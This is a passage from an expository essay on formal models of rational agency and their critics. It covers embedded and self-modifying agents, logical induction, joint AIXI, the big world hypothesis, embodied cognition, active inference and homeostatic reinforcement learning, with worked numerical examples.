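Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfection. In their model the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's choices may fall short of the best by a discounted value of up to ε. They prove that the value lost by step t can be as large as

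min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

The second term is the total value the agent can lose. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the agent can expect a value of at most 10 from any point on. A modification that will make the agent worthless after 66 steps reduces its expected value today by 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. That is within its margin of error, so it may accept the modification and lose everything 66 steps later. An agent that couldn't modify itself would still choose nearly optimally at that point, because its program would be intact. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, a modification that makes the agent worthless falls within the margin only if the loss comes after at least 917 steps.

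Discounting makes the distant damage look negligible. Errors in what the agent knows don't build up like this. If it optimises perfectly but misjudges each reward by up to 0.01, its loss with γ = 0.9 stays at or below 0.2 however long it runs. These are worst cases. The model also keeps the boundary between agent and world, by treating self-modification as a special kind of action. Tětek and colleagues note that without a boundary it is unclear what would count as modifying oneself.

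An agent that improves itself must also trust a successor whose choices it can't fully predict. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that this trust is hard to justify in formal logic. Suppose a robot has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. Logical rules strict enough to block this reasoning can also stop the robot from justifying obviously safe changes to its program. *Embedded Agency* adds that the positive results known in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome.

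### Not knowing what follows

An agent much smaller than its world might know the world's laws exactly and still be unable to work out most of their consequences. The standard model doesn't allow for such *logical uncertainty*. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a Bayesian agent that knew its own deterministic program and inputs would know its next action before choosing it.

No program can meet this standard for mathematics as a whole. Kurt Gödel's work implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. An agent could start from inconsistent probabilities and update on each theorem it proves. But then none of its hypotheses is correct, and *Embedded Agency* reports that its beliefs swing wildly, like those of the agent with the misjudged coin.

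Dutch books become unavoidable too. Suppose an agent gives one mathematical claim a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, without realising that the two are equivalent. Someone who has proved the equivalence sells the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the first claim is true, for 60 cents, and buys a matching ticket on the second claim from the agent for 30 cents. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses 30 cents. The agent would have to know every equivalence to rule out all such bets.

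*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, protects the agent only against bettors with limited computing power. It treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market where the traders are efficient programs. The prices must be set so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader may win for a while, but the prices eventually adjust to any pattern that traders can exploit. For instance, if no fast method predicts the remote digits of π, the price of a bet that pays $1 if a particular remote digit is 7 settles near 10 cents long before anyone computes the digit.

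This lets Savage's bettor assign a reasonable probability to a remote digit of π without calculating it. However, the guarantees concern the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so the agent in the five-and-ten problem can't use it alone to work out what taking the $10 would lead to.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs it is free to set, so they carry no evidence about which program runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct alternative, *joint AIXI*, whose hypotheses generate the whole history, including the agent's actions. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that action, then uses the new weights to predict the next observation.

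Researchers had mostly assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove a failure in a very simple world, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and the world sends the same digit back. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns to expect the copy, and the probability it gives to the whole series of copied digits tends to zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, because "copy the action" is one of its hypotheses and the actions don't affect the weight it gives that hypothesis. In joint AIXI the actions do affect the weights, so an adversary choosing the actions could keep favouring hypotheses that are wrong about the copying.

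The failure has a partial remedy. Joint AIXI's predictor reserves some probability for the history ending. If its predictions are rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible next digits add up to one, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable world that keeps running, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether a similar result holds for worlds that involve chance.

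Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever defeat itself by choosing the misleading sequence. No program can generate that sequence, but joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the proof can't rule out that choice. The theorem therefore shows that the predictor is vulnerable to hostile actions, but it doesn't show that the agent acts badly.

### Universes that contain the agent

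The hypotheses in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are *universes*. A universe λ gives probabilities both for the agent's next action and for what the agent then observes. If w(λ | h) is the weight of λ after history h, considering action a changes the weights to

w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) λ(a | h)

The agent uses these new weights to work out what to expect from the action. Every action must have a nonzero probability in every situation, or the agent would again be dividing by zero.

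The effect is clearest when the agent plays one round of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to a universe in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. When it considers cooperating, it rules out the second universe and expects 2. When it considers defecting, it rules out the first and expects 1. It therefore cooperates, since that has the higher expected payoff.

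A standard agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other player cooperating, regardless of its own choice. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it always defects. The embedded agent can cooperate even if the copy is imperfect. If it thinks the other player will match its choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3 − 2q, so it cooperates when q is above 3/4.

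This way of choosing is *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news. *Causal decision theory* considers only an action's effects, and its supporters say the agent should defect because its choice has no effect on its twin. Evidential reasoning can look perverse in other cases. If robots with failing batteries tend to recharge early, an evidential agent might skip a charge to avoid evidence that its battery is failing, even though skipping does nothing for the battery. The usual reply is that an agent with a battery gauge already knows the battery's condition, so its choice adds no evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* prefers the evidential theory because it makes more cooperation possible and because current AI models that predict sequences already supply the conditional probabilities it needs.

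The framework also measures how closely an agent's beliefs about itself depend on its beliefs about everything else. Split a universe λ into the agent's policy π and the environment ν. Their *degree of functional similarity* is

S = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν)) ]

In the even-odds example, each policy and each environment has probability 1/2. If the agent's beliefs about them were independent, each matching pair would have probability 1/4, but here it has 1/2, so S is one bit. The paper proves that if S is zero for every universe, the agent acts exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. With a Solomonoff prior over universes, S can't be zero for every universe, because a program that describes two similar agents can reuse code and is therefore shorter.

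The paper introduces the *reflective universal inductor* to let agents reason about others like themselves without an endless regress. The inductor is a weighted mixture of all the universes that certain machines can generate, where the machines may consult an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. The paper proves that such a mixture exists and that an agent using it comes to predict itself and the others correctly. In repeated games, each agent eventually acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the players are.

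These results depend on strong assumptions. The agents are not computable, and all of them must consult the same oracle, which the paper describes as a kind of consistency computed in advance. Agents built on the new inductor must also share a prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though the paper shows that reflective oracles avoid both restrictions. How an agent can safely modify itself is still an open question.

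The convergence theorem also covers only what follows the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that starts convinced that the $10 bill is worthless, and so never picks it up, gets no evidence to the contrary.

### A world that is always bigger

An agent inside a world also has less capacity than the world. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) is that an agent often can't store the best fixed solution and should keep adapting an approximate one. Suppose a delivery robot can store only one number, its estimate of how long the lift takes. The lift takes 20 seconds in the morning and 60 in the afternoon, and the robot makes 50 trips in each. A fixed estimate of 40 is wrong by 20 seconds on every trip, which adds up to 1,000 seconds per half-day. A robot that overwrites its estimate after each trip is wrong only on the first trip after the change, by 40 seconds.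 More memory would let it store both times, but according to the hypothesis, a big enough world always has more patterns to track.

Researchers usually study this by limiting the agent's memory or computing time by hand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent's place in the world. Its example world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer. An embedded agent is a finite group of cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state. Its capacity is finite because it has finitely many internal cells.

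The agent's objective is *interactivity*:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's next stretch of inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length when the program can use the agent's earlier inputs and outputs. The agent's score is the first length minus the second. An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its future is simple. One that follows coin tosses also scores low, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. To score high, an agent must behave in a way that is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits the score it can reach.

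No program can compute K in general, so their learning algorithm uses prediction errors. It compares a predictor that stops learning now with one that continues, and rewards the agent for the difference. They prove that if an agent with this objective stops learning, it scores lower than it could have. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the two predictors are the same once learning stops and the score is zero. The proof doesn't show that an agent with another goal, such as delivering parcels, must learn forever. They call the link between interactivity and adaptability a speculative thesis.

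In the experiments, the agent observes only its own actions, which it must keep learnable but not yet predictable. A deep network with purely linear layers did this by producing a slowly changing wave. A more conventional nonlinear network soon produced actions with no predictable structure, and its score collapsed. Making the linear network wider helped a little, and making it deeper helped much more. The test is useful for comparing learning algorithms, but it includes no outside world, so it can't show how often real tasks reward endless adaptation.

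### When the boundary does no harm

A defender can accept all these results and reply that the boundary is a harmless idealisation for an agent that is small, durable and not predicted by others. Two of the critics' theorems support this reply. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the rest of the world reaches an embedded agent's internal cells only through its inputs, the agent faces an ordinary POMDP. The theorem about functional similarity implies that an agent whose beliefs about itself and its environment are independent loses nothing by treating itself as separate from its environment.

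The boundary need not hold perfectly. Tětek and colleagues also bound the loss of an agent whose probabilities for its next observation are always slightly wrong, as they would be if the model left out a small chance of outside interference. For an error of up to ε, the loss is at most

2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε))

With γ = 0.99, an agent can collect at most 100. An error of one in a million reduces that total by at most 0.02, one in a thousand by at most 18, and one in a hundred by at most 99.5. So a sturdy office robot can ignore the person with the screwdriver if that person appears rarely enough. These bounds assume that the robot's program stays intact. If the interference reaches the program, the losses can grow with time, as they do for the imperfect self-modifier.

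Durability is largely an engineering matter, and designers can often deal with copies too. For example, two identical robots in a corridor can pass each other if the one with the lower serial number goes first. Prediction is harder to handle by design, as a card game in *Embedded Agency* shows. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by answering honestly.

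Alice loses 25 cents a game if she always hides her card, and an average of 50 cents if Bob knows that she shows low cards. Once she has drawn a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob is left at even odds. But if Bob knows that she reasons this way, he will take a hidden card to be high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. No table T for Alice's side of the game can represent this, because Bob's guess depends on what she would have done with the other card as well as on what she does with this one.

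According to *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Alice should follow the policy that looked best before she saw her card. If she does, she keeps her secret and acts much like McClennen's resolute agent. But an agent can do this only if its earlier self could foresee every situation it might meet, so the theory again requires a complete list of possibilities.

Alice is small and durable, and nobody has copied her, but the boundary between her and the world matters if even one other person understands how she thinks. The reply therefore works better for a robot among walls and lifts than for an agent among competent observers. An agent also can't use the standard model to determine which of these situations it is in, so a designer or a richer model has to judge whether the boundary is safe.

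## The view that rational action starts from the body

The agent in almost every argument so far could be a program on a server. Researchers who study *embodied cognition* think this is the standard model's mistake. They hold that limbs, senses and metabolism do much of what the model assigns to calculation, and some also hold that the body is the source of an agent's goals.

### How much the body changes

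Petracca (2021), in *Embodying Bounded Rationality*, orders such views by their distance from Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, in which an agent manipulates abstract symbols and counts as rational if its limited methods suit its surroundings. The mildest view, *embodied bounded rationality*, keeps this standard of success but replaces the abstract symbols with representations that the brain builds from its systems for sensing, moving and feeling. *Body rationality* goes a little further and treats the rest of the body as a constraint and a resource. A thumb can serve as a ruler, and people find 10 and 100 convenient for rough estimates because they have ten fingers. *Extended rationality* adds notebooks, phones and other tools.

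The most radical view, *embodied rationality*, holds that rationality consists in skilful interaction between a body and its surroundings, and rejects explanations in terms of representation and computation. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher gives the example of a patient who could no longer recognise objects. The patient called a picture of a clarinet a pencil, while his fingers began to move as if playing a clarinet.

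A defender of the standard model can accept the milder views with little change to the model. The length of an arm limits which actions are available, and the errors from using a thumb as a ruler belong in the table O. Bounded optimality already involves comparing the programs that a given machine can run, and a body is part of the machine. The radical view is harder to fit into the model, but so far it also offers less as a theory of rationality. Petracca grants that it has no existing standard of rational action to build on.

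### Two systems that drive each other

The radical view does have a mathematical language. In 1995 the cognitive scientist Randall Beer proposed treating an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems, which means two sets of equations that each feed into the other. In the notation of *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020), the agent has an internal state xₐ and the environment a state xₑ. The agent receives observations O(xₑ) and exerts controls C(xₐ), so

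dxₐ/dt = f(xₐ, O(xₑ))

dxₑ/dt = g(xₑ, C(xₐ))

Both states change all the time, and neither system waits for the other.

Suppose the office robot follows a painted line at speed v. Let y be its distance to the left of the line and θ the angle by which it points to the left. The robot turns right at a rate proportional to y, so dθ/dt = −ky. For small angles, its distance from the line changes at the rate dy/dt = vθ. If y stayed fixed, the robot would turn steadily, and if θ stayed fixed, it would drift steadily, but together the equations make it weave from side to side with a period of 2π/√(kv). With k and v both equal to 1, in metres and seconds, the period is 6.3 seconds.

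The 6.3-second rhythm of the robot's weaving comes from the interaction between the robot and the floor. Neither the floor nor any part of the robot has this rhythm on its own, so an engineer who looked only inside the robot would not find the cause of the weaving. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) makes the general point that continuing interaction can produce a process with properties of its own.

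All of this is consistent with the standard model. A POMDP with any policy that has a memory is also a pair of coupled systems, although it changes in discrete steps. The state of the world is xₑ, the contents of the memory are xₐ, and the Bayesian filter is one possible choice of f. In Beer's equations, though, xₐ doesn't have to represent anything, such as the probability of each distance from the line.

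But the equations also don't determine whether weaving is bad. A moth circling a lamp is coupled to it as closely as the robot is to its line. Critics who start from the body need a standard of success to call one kind of coupling rational and another a mistake.

### Catching a ball without predicting where it lands

The approach works well where the standard is obvious, as in sport. One way to catch a ball is to estimate its speed, spin and direction, work out where it will land and run there. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes another, the *gaze heuristic*. The fielder looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant.

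A little geometry explains why this works. Let h be the ball's height above the fielder's eyes, d the horizontal distance from the fielder to the point directly below the ball, and α the angle of gaze above the horizontal. Then tan α = h/d, so

d = h / tan α

If α stays constant, d must shrink in proportion to h. At 45°, the fielder is 20 metres away horizontally when the ball is 20 metres above eye level, and 5 metres away when it is 5 metres above. When the ball reaches eye level, the distance is zero. Wind and spin make no difference as long as the fielder can keep the angle steady.

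Sometimes no fielder could move fast enough to hold the angle α still. If a ball at its highest point is moving towards the fielder at 10 metres per second, the fielder would have to back away at the same speed, which is close to a sprinter's pace. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a less demanding rule, which is to run so that tan α rises at a steady rate. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that is in the air for a time T has a height proportional to t(T − t) at time t. A fielder who runs at a constant speed and arrives on time is at a horizontal distance from the ball proportional to T − t. Tan α is the height divided by this distance, so it is proportional to t, and a fielder who sees it rising steadily is on course.

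Both rules bring the fielder to the landing point without a belief state or a prediction of where the ball will land. They are still policies in the standard sense, since they give an action for each history of gaze angles, and one of them may well be the bounded-optimal program for a creature with legs and eyes. But if the ball passes behind a pillar, there is no angle to hold, while a fielder with even a rough prediction can keep running. The rules also don't determine whether to try for the catch or let the ball bounce, which depends on what the fielder stands to gain.

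### Where the goals come from

The standard model treats the reward function R as given. Enactivists, one branch of the embodied camp, think that a theory of rational action should explain why anything matters to the agent. Their explanation builds on the work of the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby.

Ashby pointed out that an organism has *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood pressure, which must stay between certain limits if it is to survive. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) calls the region between these limits the viability zone. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) writes the requirement in one line, where x(t) is the state of the system and Ω is the zone:

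x(t) ∈ Ω for all t ≥ 0

Unlike a sum of rewards, this does not rank states within the zone, so any temperature the body can live with is good enough. It also does not let time inside the zone make up for time outside it, so a comfortable week cannot offset an hour at a lethal temperature.

Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it can also change how it reacts when an essential variable leaves the zone. In 1948 he built one, the homeostat, from four units that sent electric currents to one another. Each unit had a switch with 25 settings, which allowed 390,625 combinations in all. When a unit's current went out of bounds, its switch kept changing settings until the whole circuit settled. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes how the machine could recover even after someone cut a wire, by switching to a different circuit. The homeostat had no model of its wiring and no list of possible faults.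 But it started to search only after something had gone wrong, which would be dangerous for an animal learning which foods are poisonous.

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde build a theory of agency on this kind of regulation. They define an agent as a system that maintains itself as a separate entity, starts some of its interactions with its surroundings, and regulates these interactions according to norms that its own activity creates. For example, sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium must keep rebuilding itself and can use sugar to do so. Swimming away from sugar is therefore a failure by the bacterium's own standard, even if no observer assigns it a utility.

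Whether the homeostat meets this definition is disputed. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) argues that Ashby's essential variables already provide internal norms, because crossing a limit triggers reorganisation from within. An enactivist can answer that Ashby chose the limits, and that the machine stays intact if its currents remain out of bounds, whereas a bacterium that fails stops existing. The same worry applies to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, which proposes that artificial agents revise Ω when they keep violating it. A standard that changes whenever the agent fails to meet it barely constrains the agent. An organism has much less freedom to revise its limits, because if it dies at 50°C, it can't choose to survive at that temperature.

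A more serious difficulty is that people want many things that don't help them stay alive, such as finishing a symphony or rescuing a stranger from a river. Di Paolo and others reply that practising a habit or way of life also keeps it going, so it too can have norms of its own. This widens the theory but weakens the link to survival that made the bacterium's goal so clear, since a destructive habit such as heavy smoking also sustains itself.

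### Acting while the world moves

The agent and environment in a POMDP take turns, but a goalkeeper who deliberates for half a second has usually let in a goal.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, propose a version of the POMDP without turns. Time advances in short ticks. At each tick t the agent may start several actions or none, and several observations may arrive or none. If Aₜ is the set of new actions and Yₜ the set of new observations, then

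sₜ₊₁ ~ F(· | sₜ, Aₜ)

Yₜ ~ O(· | sₜ)

The world changes during every tick that a robot spends thinking. Because the state s includes actions that are still under way, the robot can keep walking while it plans, and turn round if it hears an alarm halfway down a corridor.

The rest of the standard model still applies. The agent can keep a belief state, solve a Bellman equation and maximise expected discounted utility, with γ now applied per tick. Li and colleagues state that a POMDP with enough extra state variables could describe anything their framework can. They want to make the timing explicit so that designers don't leave it out.

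One of their experiments shows what can happen when designers train an agent as if deliberation took no time. An agent faces tasks with deadlines and picks one of five methods of deliberation. The slower methods are more accurate. One agent trained in a world where deliberation took time, and another in a world where it was instantaneous. Both then faced real deadlines.

| Training world | Success | Missed deadlines | Use of the slowest method |
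|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation takes time | 46.7% | 0% | 21.2% |
| Deliberation is instantaneous | 16.1% | 79.0% | 93.6% |

The second agent had learned that more thought is always better, which was true in its training world. It failed because that training used a false model of time, and any agent that learned from a wrong table T could fail in the same way. In another experiment, agents patrolled checkpoints while alarms went off elsewhere. An agent that could interrupt its routine at any tick dealt with 90.9% of the alarms, compared with 51.5% for one that had to finish each stage first. The standard model can therefore give up the convention of taking turns. Li and colleagues add that real-valued times could replace the ticks, which would bring their framework closer to Beer's equations.

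### Active inference

*Active inference*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed, also starts from survival, but its mathematics ends up close to the standard model's. Its premise is that a living thing stays within a small range of states, as a fish stays in water. An observation is *surprising*, in a technical sense, to the extent that it is improbable for a creature of that kind, and a creature that keeps its average surprise low stays within its range. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) therefore does without a value function. On its account, we call certain states valuable because the agent keeps returning to them, so their value does not explain why it returns.

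An agent usually can't calculate surprise directly, so it minimises an upper bound on it called *variational free energy*. If the agent can adopt any probability distribution as its belief, the one with the lowest free energy is exactly the one Bayes' rule gives, so Bayesian filtering remains the ideal for updating beliefs.

For actions, the agent minimises *expected free energy*, G. In the most common form, which Wei (2024) sets out in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*,

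G(a) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(b(s | o) ‖ b(s))]

The first term is the goal term. It is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers, and the probability distribution P̃ describes those preferences. The other term contains the *information gain*, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. Because of the minus sign, the agent seeks information as well as preferred outcomes. In the tiger problem, listening once at even odds has an expected information gain of 0.27 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms.

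Setting P̃(o) proportional to exp(βR(o)), where R is a reward and β is a positive number, makes log P̃(o) equal to βR(o) plus a constant. The goal term then ranks actions by expected reward, and dropping the information term leaves an expected-utility maximiser. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that when both terms are kept and β grows without limit, the usual scheme maximises reward if the agent plans one step ahead. It does not in general do so for longer plans, because it also counts later actions that the agent would have no reason to take. In the same limit, a recursive scheme from *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), in which the agent plans for its own later choices, maximises reward over any finite number of steps. If several plans are equally rewarding, it chooses the one that keeps the most future possibilities open.

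Some supporters claim that active inference contains expected utility as a special case and improves on it by making agents curious. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines their examples. In one, an agent in a T-shaped maze can immediately enter the left or right arm, where it is equally likely to find a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1 and cannot leave. Or it can first visit a cue that reveals where the reward is. An expected-utility agent that plans both steps visits the cue, because doing so is worth 1 and guessing is worth 0 on average, although supporters had described the agent as indifferent to the cue.

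Kuhn also gives an example in which active inference makes too few distinctions. A paraglider can choose a 60% chance of reaching a launch site 1 kilometre up or a 40% chance of reaching one 1.5 kilometres up, and gets nothing if the climb fails. With height as the reward and β equal to 1, the two climbs have the same expected free energy. An expected-utility agent can prefer the safer climb if its utility rises less than proportionally with height, but an active-inference agent could do so only if its preferences P̃ were changed in the same way.

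According to Wei, the usual scheme evaluates a sequence of actions as if the agent would learn nothing on the way, so it underrates actions that bring useful information, and the information term partly corrects this. He proves that the term improves the planner's guaranteed performance, under assumptions that include a suitable choice of preferences. The recursive scheme already accounts for later learning, as the Bellman equation does, so there the term is an extra reward for information and can distract the agent from its task.

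Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, regard the extra reward as an advantage. They prove that for an agent that observes as often as it likes and then commits, minimising the recursive expected free energy is the same as solving an undiscounted POMDP with the information gain, in nats, added to the reward. The weight on information is always 1, so nobody has to tune it. In a search on an eight-by-eight grid, their agent succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a planner that looked equally far ahead but counted only reward. The extra reward evidently helps agents that can't plan far enough ahead to see how information will be useful later.

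The effect of a weight of 1 depends on the units of reward, however. In the tiger problem without discounting, the bonus makes no difference with the original rewards, and the agent opens a door at a lead of three, as it should. Dividing all the rewards by 100, to 0.1, −1 and −0.01, does not change the problem for an expected-utility agent. But the agent with the bonus now waits for a lead of four, because information counts for a hundred times as much relative to the rewards. In the original units, this lowers its expected score from about 5.2 to 4.2.

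So someone must still choose the preferences and their scale. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that active inference needs a reference function just as utility theory needs a utility function, and that the theory of inference does not determine which one to use. Active inference does suggest looking for one in the states that a creature must occupy to stay alive.

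### Needs written as rewards

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer the strongest reply to the embodied critics. They build a reward function from the body's needs and keep the rest of the standard model. The state of the body is a list H of variables such as temperature and glucose, each with an ideal value hᵢ*. The body's total need, or *drive*, is its distance from the ideal:

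D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. With n = 4 and m = 2, food that lowers hunger from 4 to 3 reduces the drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. Lowering hunger from 2 to 1 gives a reward of only 3, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the animal also has a thirst of 4, lowering its hunger from 4 to 3 gives a reward of only about 4.3, which fits the observation that one strong need makes animals care less about others.

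Write Dₜ for the drive at step t, so that the reward is rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. In the discounted sum of rewards, D₁ appears once with weight −1 and once with weight γ, and every later drive appears twice in the same way. Collecting terms gives

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so when γ is below 1, a policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted need. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the ideal state, but the same equation holds for an endless life as long as the drive stays bounded.

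Suppose the drive goes from 4 to 2 to 0 on one path, and from 4 to 7 to 3 to 0 on another. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are 3.8 and 3.03, so the agent takes the first path. Without discounting, both paths earn 4, because the penalty for any increase in drive is cancelled by the reward for reversing it. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount the future to keep its body stable.

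The need for discounting depends on defining reward as a *change* in need. If the reward at each step were instead minus the remaining need, the two paths would earn −2 and −10 without discounting. Keramati and Gutkin add that other forms of discounting would also work. However, only exponential weights make the two sums agree in every case. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a path with drives of 3, 0, 5 and 0 earns more reward than one with drives of 3, 2, 0 and 0 (2.17 against 2), even though its discounted need is also larger (2.5 against 2).

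The model explains behaviour that simple corrective mechanisms like the homeostat can't. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, but when a signal preceded each daily injection, the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In a simulation, the model learned to do the same, because an early response keeps the total deviation from normal temperature small. Keramati and Gutkin give another reason to expect learning here, citing the "good regulator" theorem, according to which anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it.

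### What the rewards leave out

Once theorists can write needs as rewards, critics who start from the body can no longer claim that the standard model has no place for it. They can still object that distance from an ideal state is different from a limit beyond which the agent dies. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the ideal state and learned by trial and error. They report that none strayed more than 61 units, and take this to show how animals might learn to avoid fatal extremes. But the simulation included no fatal limit, and at least one agent would have died if the limit had been 50 units.

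A defender can add death as a state the agent cannot leave, give a reward of 1 for every step the agent is alive, and drop the distance. Even then, discounting can conflict with Ashby's requirement. Suppose one plan carries a 10% risk of death at the next step and none afterwards, while another carries a 1% risk at every step forever. The first gives the agent a 90% chance of staying within the limits forever, and the second gives it no chance. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are 9.1 and 9.17, so the agent chooses the second plan, under which it is certain to die eventually. As with the delivery robot that could avoid the crowd, a patient enough agent makes the safer choice, which in this case requires γ above about 0.91.

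Another objection is that the standard model does not specify which reward an agent should maximize. Thirsty animals will work for water that they can taste, but not for water that goes straight into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain calculates reward from an estimate based on taste, which sweeteners can distort. To model overeating, they add a bonus T for very tasty food, and the simulated animal then settles above its ideal weight. Its behaviour is optimal for the reward with the bonus, but it makes the animal ill. Keramati and Gutkin call this behaviour irrational, which assumes that bodily needs set the standard. The enactivists have an argument for that assumption.

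The argument covers only part of what agents want. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory does not yet apply to social rewards or the pleasure of novelty, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. Enactivists have the same problem when they extend their account from metabolism to habits and ways of life.

The two sides differ most over machines. An engineer could copy the drive function into a mains-powered robot, which would then seek "food" and avoid "cold" even though its existence depended on neither. For an enactivist, the robot would only be imitating an agent with goals. A defender of the standard model can agree that the bacterium's goals are more truly its own than the robot's, and still hold that once the goals are fixed, the same mathematics determines what is rational for each to do.

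## Whether every behaviour can be described by the model

Many successful systems store no probabilities, including bacteria, thermostats and the small counter that solves the tiger problem. Defenders of the standard model reply that this doesn't matter, because a successful agent behaves *as if* it had beliefs and goals. An as-if description explains behaviour by beliefs and goals that an observer attributes to the system, whatever goes on inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. Critics object that such descriptions are too easy to give to support the model, since an observer could also say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. Several theorems show how little a system has to do to fit an as-if description, and when the description is informative.

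### Reading beliefs into a machine

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider a machine that changes its internal state when it receives an input. An *interpretation map* ψ assigns to each internal state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states of some outside world. The observer also supplies a model of how that world changes and produces inputs. If input o takes the machine from m to m′, the interpretation is consistent only if

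ψ(m′) = the Bayesian update of ψ(m) on o

This must hold for every input that the attributed beliefs consider possible.

The tiger counter meets the condition. Let its state k be the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right, and let ψ(k) give odds of (0.85/0.15)ᵏ that the tiger is on the left. Another sound from the left adds one to k and multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, as Bayes' rule requires.

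The counter would meet that condition equally well if the observer replaced 0.85 with 0.65, because nothing in the counter records how accurately it hears. In another example from the same paper, a machine keeps separate tallies of heads and tails, both starting at one. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias, or as working out whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.60 under the first interpretation and 0.75 under the second. Both interpretations are consistent, and neither has to be true of the actual coin.

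The condition excludes some interpretations. If a finite machine can move from any state to any other on any input, a consistent interpretation must give every state the same belief. But every machine has at least this trivial kind of interpretation.

Biehl and Virgo (2022) add actions and goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They count a machine as solving a POMDP if it has a consistent interpretation and its action in every state is optimal for the belief attributed to that state. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never observes them. Requiring optimal actions is stricter than requiring only a consistent interpretation, since a counter that opens a door after one sound does not solve the tiger problem with its usual rewards.

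Even so, many different POMDPs can fit the same machine. A counter that opens a door at a lead of two is optimal both for an agent with γ = 0.75 that loses 1 each time it listens and for an agent with γ = 0.95 that loses 2. An observer who sees only the counter can't tell whether the agent discounts the future more heavily or loses more by listening.

### Every deterministic policy is ideal for something

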